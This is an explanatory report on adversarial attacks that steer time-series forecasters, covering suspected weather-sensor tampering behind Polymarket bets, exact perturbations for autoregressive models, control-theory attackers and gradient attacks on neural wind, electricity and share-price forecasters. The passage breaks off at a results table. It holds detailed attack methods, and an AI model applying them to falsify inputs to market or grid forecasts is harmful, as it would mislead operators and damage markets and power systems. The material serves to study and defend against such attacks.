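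Outsiders may also be able to tamper with a data source. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped by 4 and 5 degrees. The second jump, from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees, took 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket, a prediction market, was using this station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Bets for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the high on 15 April would not be 18 degrees.

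The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about tampering with an automated data system, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN). The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. That July statement still describes the sensors only as possibly hacked, and the authorities have not said publicly who was responsible.

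If someone did tamper with the station, they manipulated the measured outcome, not a forecast. The bets depended on the day's highest reading, so a single false reading was enough to change the result, but only if it was too high. A weather model that used the station's data would also have taken in the false readings, but the complaint and the investigation are about the measurements.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone steering a deployed machine-learning forecaster by altering its inputs. The closest is probably the Rumford baseline, a working estimate of future load that a firm pushed upwards for money. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that forecasters are safe, because a small steady bias is hard to notice and a company that found one might keep quiet. But the people in these cases who had a motive also had simpler methods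 than an optimised perturbation, such as submitting a false estimate, making a few small trades or running a generator differently for a week.

### What the attacker has to know

Published attacks often assume knowledge that few of these people would have, such as the model's parameters. Chen and Zhu tested how much this matters in a simulation of 50 time steps. The attacker wanted each forecast of the next value to equal 2. One attacker knew both the forecaster's model and the process that generated the data. The other knew neither and only watched the values and forecasts for the first 17 steps. It then fitted simple linear models to these observations, used them to choose its next perturbation, and refitted them after every step.

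Chen and Zhu gave both attackers a score that combined the distance from the target with the effort spent, where lower was better. Over 100 runs, the informed attacker averaged 1.43 and the uninformed attacker averaged 4.20. In the run they plotted, the uninformed attacker's forecasts were erratic for about five steps and then stayed close to the target. So the uninformed attacker did worse but could still steer the forecasts, at least when the forecaster used only the latest value. However, this attacker could see every forecast, and many companies keep theirs private.

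Another common assumption, which Alfeld and colleagues make, is that the attacker sees the whole input window before changing any of it. This is realistic for an employee who can edit a stored file just before the forecast runs, but not for a trader, who cannot change past trades. Chen and Zhu's attacker has to act at each step without knowing what random changes will come next, which fits a trader or a factory better.

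A directional or exact-target attacker can compute a perturbation without knowing the true future, but still needs some idea of what will happen to profit from it. InterGen's false notifications made money because demand was going to be high on those evenings, which anyone in the industry could have predicted.

### Attacking only some of the time

Many attacks also assume that the attacker can change every value the model reads. INTARG, an attack that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues published in April 2026, does not. They tested it on electricity use recorded every minute in one household and in 25 homes around Austin, Texas. The forecaster is a small neural network that works from a rolling buffer of recent data. The attacker knows the network's parameters and attacks fewer than 10% of the time steps, choosing those where the prediction interval is among the widest tenth of recent intervals.

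The main result is an error up to 2.42 times that of another attack, which was made at a similar rate but without regard to the intervals. INTARG therefore did not necessarily multiply the forecaster's normal error by 2.42. On the Texas data, with each change capped at 0.05 of the variable's range, the RMSE was 0.241 under INTARG and 0.100 under the other attack. The advantage depends heavily on the cap. In the single household, the same method's ratio was 2.17 with a cap of 0.05 but only 1.08 with a cap of 0.15. The researchers measured the error only on the attacked steps, and including the other 90% or more would probably make it much smaller.

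A bigger problem is how INTARG chooses when to attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign that the model is confident, but a wide interval normally means that the model is unsure, and they write that intervals widen when demand is volatile. Their rule therefore seems to pick the moments when the forecaster is least certain, many of which fall in periods of peak demand. The forecasts at those moments would probably have been worse than average even without an attack. They do not report the error without an attack for the same steps, so some of the 2.42 may come from choosing hard moments rather than from the perturbation.

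The same doubt applies to the finding that INTARG is harder to detect. The researchers scored a detector with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. In one household test, the detector scored 0.369 against the other attack and 0.165 against INTARG. Genuine readings may also look more unusual when demand is volatile, which could cause detection errors whatever the attacker does.

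INTARG also leaves a window unchanged whenever its interval is narrow, even if it shares readings with a window attacked a moment earlier. The same stored reading may therefore need to have an altered value in the earlier window and its true value in the later one.

INTARG is untargeted, so its results do not show how well a selective attacker could steer forecasts. Attacking rarely is a serious handicap for someone who wants a lasting bias, because a 50 MW push on one forecast in ten moves the mean error by only 5 MW. It would matter much less to a saboteur who needs a shortage on one winter evening, or to a generating company that profits only at the evening peak, because altering a few forecasts at the right time could be enough for either.

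## Steering a linear autoregressive forecast: the case that can be solved exactly

For one family of forecasters, an attacker who knows the model can calculate the best perturbation exactly, and can also work out which futures no perturbation will ever produce. These are linear autoregressive models, which predict the next value as a weighted sum of the last few:

x_t = θ_1 x_{t−1} + θ_2 x_{t−2} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}

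The order of a linear autoregressive model, d, is the number of past values it uses. Alfeld and colleagues used these models recursively in their 2016 study of attractive attacks, which pull a forecast towards a chosen series.

### Monday and Tuesday

The paper's running example has an order of 2, with weights of 0.5 on the latest value and −0.6 on the one before. The forecaster uses Monday's and Tuesday's values to predict the rest of the working week. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are

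Wednesday = 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
Thursday = 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1.0
Friday = 0.5 × (−1.0) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

Suppose an attacker wants a higher forecast for Wednesday and may change each past value by up to 0.2. Tuesday has a positive weight and Monday a negative one, so the attacker raises Tuesday to 2.2 and lowers Monday to 0.8. Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.22, to 0.62. These changes also lower two forecasts the attacker did not target: Thursday's falls by 0.01, to −1.01, and Friday's by 0.137, to −0.877.

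Following each past value through the recursion gives its effect on every forecast:

| Forecast | Effect of adding 1 to Monday | Effect of adding 1 to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Thursday | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| Friday | +0.21 | −0.475 |

These effects are the same whatever values the attacker starts from, because the model is linear. The attacker can change only two numbers, Monday's and Tuesday's values, and so cannot set all three forecasts independently. With a large enough budget, the attacker can choose any forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday, but those two determine Friday's forecast, which always equals 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's.

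The model therefore cannot produce the target [1, 10, 10]. If the forecast is 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, Friday has to be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. If the attacker cares about all three days equally, the closest series the model can produce is about [−1.1, 11.7, 6.5], which spreads the error over the three days. Alfeld and colleagues call the distance between this series and the target, here about 4.4, the attacker's "disappointment".

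Even that compromise would require changing Monday from 1 to about −15 and Tuesday from 2 to about −20, which any operator would notice. So a target can be out of reach either because the model can't produce it from any inputs or because producing it would require changes large enough to be noticed. A model that uses more past values would give the attacker more freedom. For example, if a model of order 5 forecasts ten days ahead, the attacker can set at most five of the ten forecasts.

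### The best perturbation

To find the best perturbation for any target, Alfeld and colleagues write the recursion as a matrix. For the example week, with semicolons between the rows, it is

S = [ 0, 1, 0 ; 0, 0, 1 ; 0, −0.6, 0.5 ]

Multiplying a list of three consecutive values by S drops the oldest, moves the other two up and puts the next forecast at the end. Starting from (0, 1, 2), where the 0 is only padding, one multiplication gives (1, 2, 0.4) and three give (0.4, −1.0, −0.74), the full forecast. In general, for a horizon of h steps, the forecast after the attack is

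S^h (x + Zδ)

where x holds the original values, δ holds the attacker's changes and Z pads δ with zeros to the right length. (This assumes that the horizon is at least as long as the order.) Call the original forecast p = S^h x, and let M = S^h Z, which for the example week contains exactly the numbers in the table. The attacked forecast is then p + Mδ.

The attacker wants this to be close to a target y*, and a matrix W says how much each step of the horizon matters. The weighted squared distance from the target is a quadratic function of δ. After dropping the part that δ cannot affect, and halving the rest for convenience, the attacker has to

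minimise ½ δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, with Q = MᵀWM and c = MᵀW(p − y*)

Q depends only on the forecaster's model and the attacker's priorities. The current data and the target enter through c, so the best perturbation changes from one forecast to the next.

An untargeted attacker can sometimes skip that last step. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) looks for the perturbation that moves a linear forecast as far as possible from the original, with a limit on the sum of the squared changes. The answer is the leading singular vector of the matrix M, which is the same every day regardless of the data. For the example week, it lowers Monday by 0.64 for every 0.77 it adds to Tuesday. Reversing both signs works just as well for an untargeted attacker, but it would move a steering attacker's forecast in the wrong direction.

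Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, get the same kind of answer for Spacetime, a neural forecaster, if they ignore its nonlinear layers. Their bound on the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the horizon if the loop that feeds predictions back into the model is unstable. They leave steering towards a specific false prediction to future work.

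### Three kinds of limit

Without any limit, the attacker could always get the closest forecast to the target that the model can produce. Alfeld and colleagues consider three limits and describe a scenario for each.

In the first story, a website forecasts its daily visits to decide where to place advertisements, and a hacker controls a network of infected computers. The hacker can create at most β false visits a day and can't remove real ones, so each day's change must lie between 0 and β, which is a per-step limit.

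The second attacker trades in a futures market, where people bet on later prices. This attacker has a store of the commodity of size β and can use it to inflate past values but not to deflate them, so each change must be positive or zero. The changes can add up to at most β.

Both problems are convex quadratic programmes. The function to minimise is shaped like a bowl, or like a trough if several perturbations are equally good, and the limits define a region with flat sides. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum, and standard software finds it reliably. There is usually no formula for the solution, but the attacker can calculate it to any precision. Exact solutions also exist for some limits on things other than the perturbation's size. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) derives one for biasing an operator's estimate of a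 linear system while barely raising a detector's alarm rate.

The third limit is a cost of effort, and it does give a formula. The story is about a paper mill, like the real case in Rumford, that can raise its electricity use by turning on heaters or lower it by cutting production. Either way it pays, and the cost grows faster than the change. If the cost is λδᵀHδ, where H holds the relative cost of changing each value and λ sets the overall price, the attacker minimises

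½ δᵀQδ + cᵀδ + λδᵀHδ

Setting the slope to zero gives Qδ + c + 2λHδ = 0, and so

δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹ c

Suppose an attacker in the example week wants to raise Wednesday's forecast by 1 and leave Thursday and Friday alone, giving the three days equal weight. With no penalty on the size of the changes, the best attack lowers Monday by 1.01 and raises Tuesday by 0.34. Wednesday's forecast rises by only 0.78, because pushing it to 1 would disturb the other two days too much. With equal penalties on both days and λ at 0.25, the best change to Monday shrinks to −0.51, because the last half of the original change gained the attacker comparatively little. The change to Tuesday stays almost the same at +0.32, and Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.46.

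### Natural gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues tested attacks with a limit on the total change to past prices, using US natural gas prices from 2014. They subtracted the average price, fitted a model of order 5 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike to 0.15 above the average on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted it to dip to 0.15 below on the same days. Both wanted the forecast to stay at the average on the other eight days but cared much less about those. Each could add at most 0.1 in total across the past five prices and could not lower any of them.

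The attacker who wanted high prices produced both spikes, and the forecast came very close to the best series the model could produce. The attacker who wanted low prices got near the second dip but fell well short of the first. The closest series the model could produce did include the first dip, so the shortfall came from the rule against subtracting. In a linear model, reversing the sign of every change would turn any upward push into an equal downward push, but an attacker who can only inflate prices can't do this. To lower a forecast, this attacker has to raise past prices that have a negative effect on it, and those prices may be few or their effects weak.

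The result comes from a single fitted model with one set of starting prices and a rule about what the attacker can do, so it doesn't show that gas forecasts are easier to push up than down in general. An attacker who could only hide demand, for example, would have the opposite problem. The attacker also knew the model and could calculate the result in advance. The experiment adds a sense of scale to the algebra by showing that changes totalling 0.1 were enough to reshape a ten-day forecast.

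The researchers also compared the exact solution with two cruder methods. A "greedy" attacker found the best change to the latest value, fixed it, and then worked backward through the earlier values one at a time. A "random" attacker tried 100 perturbations and kept the best. Over 1,000 artificial models, each with its own random target, greedy did slightly better than random on average, and both did much worse than the exact solution. On the gas model, where the attacker could raise or lower each value within a limit, greedy came quite close to the exact solution, and the gap shrank as the limit tightened. An attacker restricted to small changes may therefore lose little by using a cruder method, at least against some models.

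### Is a chosen series the right goal?

This framework assumes that the attacker wants a particular forecast and wants to make small changes. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, objects to both assumptions. An attacker usually wants to cause a bad decision, and many different forecasts may lead to it. In one of Naveiro's simulations, a supermarket would normally stock 136 units of a product for the weekend. The attacker fakes past sales so that the supermarket stocks 116, and doesn't care which forecast causes this.

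Small changes can also be noticeable, because a series of slight changes in the same direction can look like a break in the data. Naveiro found one set of false sales figures by making the changes as small as possible, and another by keeping the figures plausible by the standards of the supermarket's own monitoring. Both sets cut the order to 116 units, but only the first would have triggered an alert.

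The first objection is a good one, but it damages the linear method less than it may seem. If a decision depends on the total forecast for a weekend, for example, the attacker can replace the target series with a condition on that total, and the problem is still a quadratic programme. The second objection is more serious, because the exact solution is only useful to the extent that the budget is a good proxy for the risk of discovery. Naveiro's alternative uses a search that finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one.

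### Acting one step at a time

Alfeld and colleagues point out that an attacker who must choose Monday's value before knowing Tuesday's can never do better than one who sees both. Chen and Zhu's attacker has the same limitation, but also affects what happens next by changing the real quantity instead of the record.

In the linear case, the environment follows its own autoregressive rule, with weights a that may differ from the forecaster's:

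x_{t+1} = a_1 x_t + a_2 x_{t−1} + … + u_t + w_t

Here u_t is the attacker's push and w_t is a random change that nobody can predict. At every step the forecaster looks at the latest values and issues a new forecast ŷ_t, for which the attacker has a target y*_t. The attacker wants to keep the expected total cost low over the whole attack:

cost = expected value of the sum over t of [ ‖ŷ_t − y*_t‖² + λu_t² ]

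The first term is the distance between forecast and target, which the attacker can again weight by step, and the second is the effort. Control engineers have long known how to minimise such an objective. They call the solution a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), because the system is linear and the objective quadratic, and normally use it to keep a machine on course.

The method works backwards from the end. At the last step there is no future to worry about, so the best push balances one forecast against one effort, and it turns out to be a fixed number plus a multiple of the current state. The lowest cost still to come is then a quadratic function of the state, which the attacker adds to the cost of the step before and minimises again. Repeating this back to the start gives a rule for every step:

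u_t = k_t − K_t z_t

where z_t is the list of recent values. The attacker can calculate all the k's and K's before the attack begins and then only has to plug in what happens. The random changes raise the expected cost but don't alter the rule, as long as they average zero and are independent from step to step.

In the earlier example, half of each value carries over to the next step, but the forecaster's model uses 0.6 instead of 0.5. Suppose the attacker wants every forecast to be 2, and λ is 0.1. At the last step the best push is 2.61 − 0.39x, where x is the current value. One step earlier it is 2.77 − 0.40x. The earlier push is a little stronger because half of it carries over and helps steer the next forecast.

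An attacker who ignored that benefit would use the weaker push at both steps. If x starts at 0 and there are no random changes, the two-step cost would be 1.19 instead of 1.18, so planning ahead helps very little here.

### When planning matters

In other systems planning makes an enormous difference, as the Monday and Tuesday model shows. Suppose effort costs almost nothing and the attacker wants the forecast for the next day to equal 1 every day. The forecast is 0.5 times today's value minus 0.6 times yesterday's, so hitting the target exactly requires

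today's value = 2 + 1.2 × yesterday's value

Starting from zero, the values have to be 2, then 4.4, then 7.28, and after twenty days about 373, because each correction requires a larger value the next day. The attacker can keep the values much smaller over time by holding them at −10 every day, since 0.5 × (−10) − 0.6 × (−10) = 1. Reaching −10 requires planning ahead and accepting a few negative forecasts first, so an attacker who looks only at the next forecast will never start in that direction.

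The forecaster in this example is sound, and without an attack its predictions settle to zero. It is vulnerable because the older value has a larger weight than the newer one. Whether a real model has this kind of weighting depends on how it was fitted.

### Nonlinear and unknown environments

The backward calculation needs a linear environment. For a nonlinear one, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the attacker plans all the remaining pushes as if no more random changes will occur, makes only the first push, sees what happens and plans again. To make each plan, the attacker guesses a path, replaces the environment with a linear approximation around that path, solves the resulting LQR problem and uses the solution as the next guess, repeating until the path stops changing. This method, called iterative LQR, may settle on a plan that is only better than similar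 plans, so the guarantee of the linear case no longer holds.

An attacker who doesn't know the model has to estimate it, and a linear recursive forecaster can give itself away remarkably fast. Alfeld and colleagues point out that someone who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1.0 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the order is 2, can recover both weights exactly. Thursday's forecast gives one equation and Friday's gives another:

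−1.0 = 0.4θ_1 + 2θ_2
−0.74 = −1.0θ_1 + 0.4θ_2

The only solution is θ_1 = 0.5 and θ_2 = −0.6. A forecaster who publishes several days ahead is, in effect, publishing the model.

The environment is harder to learn because random changes add noise to every observation. Chen and Zhu's uninformed attacker combines replanning with system identification, which means fitting a model to a system's observed behaviour. The attacker's own pushes improve the fit because they move the system to values it would seldom reach by itself and show how it responds there. But early pushes based on a poor fit can be badly wrong, and someone tampering with a real market or power system would have to make those mistakes where others could see them.

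## Steering neural forecasts with gradients, and measuring whether it worked

A linear model responds to a given change in the same way whatever the input is, so the attacker in the Monday and Tuesday example could write down the effects once, in a table. In a neural network, the effect of adding 1 to a reading depends on that reading and on all the others. An attacker can still calculate the effect of a very small change from a given starting point by using the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast a chosen loss rises as each input rises. Developers use gradients to adjust a network's parameters during training. An attacker with white-box access uses the same software to adjust the inputs instead.

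### One large step or many small ones

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 for image classifiers. It ignores the size of each slope and uses only its sign. An untargeted attacker moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇L( f(x), y ) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. To steer the forecast, the attacker replaces the true values y with a target y* and changes the plus to a minus, so that the step reduces the distance to the target:

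x′ = x − ε · sign( ∇L( f(x), y* ) )

A single step can overshoot the target, as the demand model with weights of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1 shows. Suppose it forecasts 1,000 MW, the attacker wants 1,020 MW, and each reading can change by up to 50 MW. FGSM raises the latest and oldest readings by 50 MW and lowers the middle one by 50 MW, which raises the forecast to 1,050 MW. The forecast is now 30 MW from the target, farther than the 20 MW it started with.

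Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) − α · sign( ∇L( f(x(k)), y* ) ) )

The clip operation cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. With steps of 10 MW, the forecast in the example reaches 1,010 and then 1,020, where the slope is zero and the attack stops. A directional attacker can use the same procedure without a target by climbing the gradient of the forecast itself.

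PGD can still end at a poor solution. For example, demand might be 1,000 MW at 18 degrees, rising by 10 MW for each degree below that because of heating and by 30 MW for each degree above it because of air conditioning. The forecast temperature is 17 degrees, and an attacker who wants a high demand forecast can change it by up to 5 degrees. At 17 degrees, demand rises as the temperature falls, so PGD lowers the temperature to 12 degrees. This gives a forecast of 1,060 MW, although 22 degrees would have given 1,120 MW.

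A common remedy is to start from a random point within the budget, which here would land on the warm side 40% of the time. Su and colleagues use the name PGD only for the version with a random start and call the version without one the basic iterative method. Heinrich and colleagues use the name PGD but start from the original input, because a random start made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

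A random start can weaken an attack if the steps are too short. Su and colleagues allow ten steps of ε/10, so a perturbation that starts on the wrong side of zero can't reach the opposite limit. In one of their tests, PGD raised the mean squared error by 60% and the basic iterative method raised it by 86%, and the short steps probably explain much of that gap. Heinrich and colleagues take 100 steps of 2ε/100, enough to cross the whole allowed range.

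Repeated steps may add little when the attacker only wants a large error. Su and colleagues found that FGSM raised the average squared error on the electricity transformer data by 6.1%, while the basic iterative method raised it by 6.3%. Small steps matter more when the target is close to the original forecast.

### A penalty for leaving the range

To keep a bounded attack inside its range, Heinrich and colleagues subtract a penalty from the loss:

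maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) − λ · P( f(x + δ) )

The penalty P, weighted by λ, is zero inside the range and grows with distance outside it. PGD then performs gradient ascent on the whole expression.

Suppose the true value is 990 MW, the forecast is 1,000 MW and the range runs from 980 to 1,030 MW. If both terms are squared distances, the attack pushes the forecast up, away from the truth, until pushing further would add more penalty than gain. With λ at 5, it stops at 1,040 MW, well outside the range. With λ at 1,000, the value Heinrich and colleagues use throughout, it stops at 1,030.04 MW.

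When the original forecast is far outside the range, a weight this large makes the penalty dominate from the start, so the attack first moves the forecast to the nearest edge of the range, much as an exact-target attack would, and only then tries to increase the error. The formula also uses the true future values, so a real attacker would need a substitute for them, as in an untargeted attack.

### Share prices and household electricity

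Govindarajulu and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD and a modified version of Auto-PGD, which adds momentum and halves its step size when progress stalls, on two datasets. The first held five years of daily Google share data, used to predict the opening price. The second held one household's electricity measurements from 2006 to 2010, resampled to hourly values and used to predict power use. The forecaster for both was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Without an attack, its RMSE was 0.040 on the normalised share data and 0.085 on the household data.

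Their directional target for a positive forecast is either twice its value or zero. The capped target cuts the forecast off at 0.9 for the shares and 0.2 for the household. They also ran both kinds of attack on a stretch of only 50 time steps. All three methods shifted the share forecasts up or down equally well at small budgets, but FGSM failed at capping. It pushed the forecasts down instead of clipping them at the threshold, the same overshoot as in the 1,020 MW example.

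The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (0 for identical distributions) between the error sizes before and after each attack, with a budget of 0.1. The modified Auto-PGD's statistic was always within 0.004 of PGD's.

| Attack | Shares, FGSM | Shares, PGD | Household, FGSM | Household, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upward | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
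| Downward | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Capped | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Upward, 50 steps only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Downward, 50 steps only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Capped, 50 steps only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The gap between FGSM and PGD on the household data may come from the target. Household power use is mostly low on the normalised scale, so doubling a forecast often requires only a small rise, such as from 0.05 to 0.10. PGD can stop at the target, whereas FGSM always uses its full perturbation budget.

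The low values for the 50-step attacks are weak evidence that the attacks are hard to notice. The share test set covers about 250 trading days, so an attack on 50 of them leaves roughly four fifths of the errors unchanged. This keeps the statistic from rising much above 0.2, however badly the attack distorts those 50 days. An operator who compared those days with the rest might easily notice the attack.

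The perturbed inputs also had more rapid fluctuations than the original data. Govindarajulu and colleagues suggest that a simple check of the input's frequencies could detect this, at least in longer windows. They relied mostly on plots to judge whether the forecasts reached their targets, and the statistic in the table measures only how the errors changed.

### Three scores for one attack

Heinrich and colleagues measure lost accuracy and movement towards the target separately. Let E be the forecast's RMSE against the true values and D its RMSE against the attacker's target. The performance robustness score (PRS) is

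PRS = min( exp( 1 − E_after / E_before ), 1 )

and the deformation robustness score (DRS) is

DRS = min( exp( 1 − D_before / D_after ), 1 )

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the attack had no effect by that measure. If an attack doubles the error, the PRS is about 0.37, and if it halves the distance to the target, the DRS is also about 0.37. For a bounded attack, D includes only the part of the forecast that lies outside the range.

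The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

TARS = 2 × PRS × DRS / ( PRS + DRS )

A harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a model gets a high TARS only if it keeps its accuracy and resists the attacker's target. A more general version lets the user give one of the two scores more weight.

The earlier 50 MW upward attack on the demand model, which raised the RMSE from 100 to 112 MW, gives a PRS of 0.89, which looks robust. But if the attacker's target was the original forecast plus 50 MW, the DRS is 0 because the attack hit the target exactly. Conversely, an attacker who wants a steadily rising forecast may produce a useless one that is no closer to the target, with a DRS of 1 and a PRS near 0. The TARS is close to 0 in both cases, so readers need the two separate scores to tell whether the attacker got what they wanted.

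Because the PRS is relative, the same increase in error also lowers an accurate model's score more. If an attack raised one model's RMSE from 5% to 13% of capacity, that model's PRS would be about 0.2, even if 13% was another model's normal error. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler relative score, the fraction by which an attack increases the distance from a reference series or, for a targeted attack, reduces it. This score measures progress towards the attacker's goal but not the accuracy lost in the process.

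### Two wind power models

Heinrich and colleagues applied these scores to two kinds of wind power forecaster. The first kind is an LSTM that predicts the output of a single wind farm for the next eight hours. Its inputs are the farm's measured output over the past 12 hours and a wind-speed forecast for each of the next eight. The team trained one LSTM for each of ten Australian farms, using data from 2012 and 2013.

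The second model predicts onshore wind generation for all of Germany, also for eight hours ahead. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type designed for images. For each hour it predicts, its input is five hourly maps of forecast wind speed, each with 100 × 85 cells. The researchers trained and tested eight copies on different periods between January 2019 and June 2021.

The attacker knew each model's parameters and could change only the wind speeds, by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. The researchers chose this limit using the power curve of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115. A change of that size should never alter the turbine's real output by more than 10% of its rated power, so a forecast that moves much further is not responding to the wind as a turbine would.

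They compared untargeted PGD with the most damaging of 100 random noise samples. They also trained a second version of each model on inputs altered by untargeted PGD, a defence known as adversarial training. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model and training | No attack | Noise | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Wind farm, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
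| Germany map, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany map, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

Under attack, the map model's error rose by about 41 percentage points, far more than the 10% that the same change in wind could cause at a turbine. The wind-farm model's error rose by only 2.4 points. Random noise barely harmed either model, so the map model's larger increase came from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

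For the steering attacks, the researchers set four exact target forecasts: rising, falling, constant and zigzag. They included the zigzag to test how arbitrary a forecast the attacker could force. For the bounded attacks, they used four ranges, each covering a quarter of installed capacity. The table gives the average TARS.

| Attacker's goal | Wind farm, ordinary | Wind farm, adversarial | Germany map, ordinary | Germany map, adversarial |
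|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 0–25% of capacity | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 25–50% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 50–75% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 75–100% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

With ordinary training, an attacker could make the map model predict almost anything, including a zigzag that no real weather would produce. The changes to the maps were visible in a side-by-side comparison but mostly inconspicuous. The lowest range was the hardest to force, with a DRS of 0.59 and a PRS of 0.12, so in that case much of the low TARS came from lost accuracy. (The TARS of 0.10 is lower than those two averages would give, because the researchers calculated it for each forecast before averaging.)

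The attack barely changed the wind-farm model's forecasts. In one example, the forecast did not closely match the target until the budget reached 3.0 standard deviations, which is 20 times the normal limit and equivalent to about 10 metres per second. The falsified wind speeds also tended to take the same shape as the target forecast, so the attacker had to supply rising wind to get a rising power forecast. Heinrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the model behaved in a physically correct way even under attack.

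### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training cut the map model's error under untargeted attack by 38 points and raised its error without an attack by about 1 point. At least three quarters of the exact-target attacks on this model left a TARS of practically zero before the training, and at least three quarters left a TARS above 0.55 afterward, although some individual attacks still succeeded.

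For the wind-farm model, it lowered the error under attack by 0.31 points but raised the normal error by 0.34, so the operator would lose more accuracy on every ordinary day than they would gain during an attack. The improvement in PRS from 0.79 to 0.84 does not reflect this loss, because the score compares each model with its own normal error.

The retrained map model had a PRS of 0.82 under untargeted PGD, the attack meant to do the most damage to accuracy, but between 0.61 and 0.79 under seven of the eight steering attacks. If both kinds of attack found the best perturbation for their aims within the same budget, the one that maximises error would do at least as much harm as the others, so untargeted PGD must often have missed the best perturbation. The model had trained against exactly that attack, with the same settings, and had probably learned to resist it in particular. A developer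 who tested the retrained model with untargeted PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness.

Heinrich and colleagues also tested the retrained models only at the budget used in training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of classifiers, describes robustness from adversarial training as highly specific to the budget, so the map model might do much worse against changes of 1 metre per second. Anand and Pappas don't fix ε, and instead let the attack continue until the next step would set off an anomaly detector. Adversarial training against that untargeted attack cut the mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%, a much smaller reduction than the map model's.

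### Was it the number of inputs?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the map model was so vulnerable because it has so many inputs. The attacker could alter eight wind speeds in the wind-farm model but 5 × 100 × 85 = 42,500 values for each hour the map model predicted. Research on image classifiers has found that more inputs make attacks easier.

A linear model shows how that could work, and why having many inputs isn't enough by itself. The forecast can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the model averages its n inputs, each weight is 1/n and the largest shift is ε, however many inputs there are. If the weights have mixed signs and a size of about 1/√n, the largest shift is about √n × ε, which is 2.8ε for eight inputs and 206ε for 42,500. Random noise mostly cancels out in such a model, while the effects of a perturbation that matches the signs of the weights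 add up. This would fit the map model's results, but a neural network isn't linear and nobody measured its weights in this way.

The number of inputs is a plausible but untested explanation, and there are others. The attacker could change everything the map model uses as input, but couldn't change the 12 hours of measured output that the wind-farm model also uses. The two models also differ in architecture, country and the quantity they predict. A test that kept the German data and the CNN but used coarser maps would help to separate these causes.

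### Matching the target's frequencies

Apart from clipping, each step of FGSM or PGD changes every input by the same amount, which tends to leave a jagged pattern. Feng and colleagues instead adapt a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed for image classifiers. It optimises the altered input directly, so different readings can change by different amounts. Feng and colleagues' version minimises the size of the perturbation plus the squared distance between the forecast and the target.

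Fre-CW, their extension, adds a second loss based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves, from slow cycles to rapid jitter. With w as the weight on frequencies, it minimises

(1 − w) × ( size of perturbation + distance to target ) + w × ( change in the input's frequencies + distance from the target's frequencies )

The first frequency term discourages jitter in the input, and the second rewards a forecast with the same rhythms as the target. (One equation in the paper compares the forecast's frequencies with those of the original forecast, which would work against the attack. The step-by-step algorithm uses the target.)

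They tested it on six datasets, with a budget of 0.25 on normalised data and forecasts 96 steps long. The forecasters were PatchTST, which is based on the transformer architecture also used in language models, and DLinear, a simple linear model. The table gives the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecasts and the target, so lower numbers mean better steering.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Adapted Carlini–Wagner | Fre-CW |
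|---|---|---|---|---|
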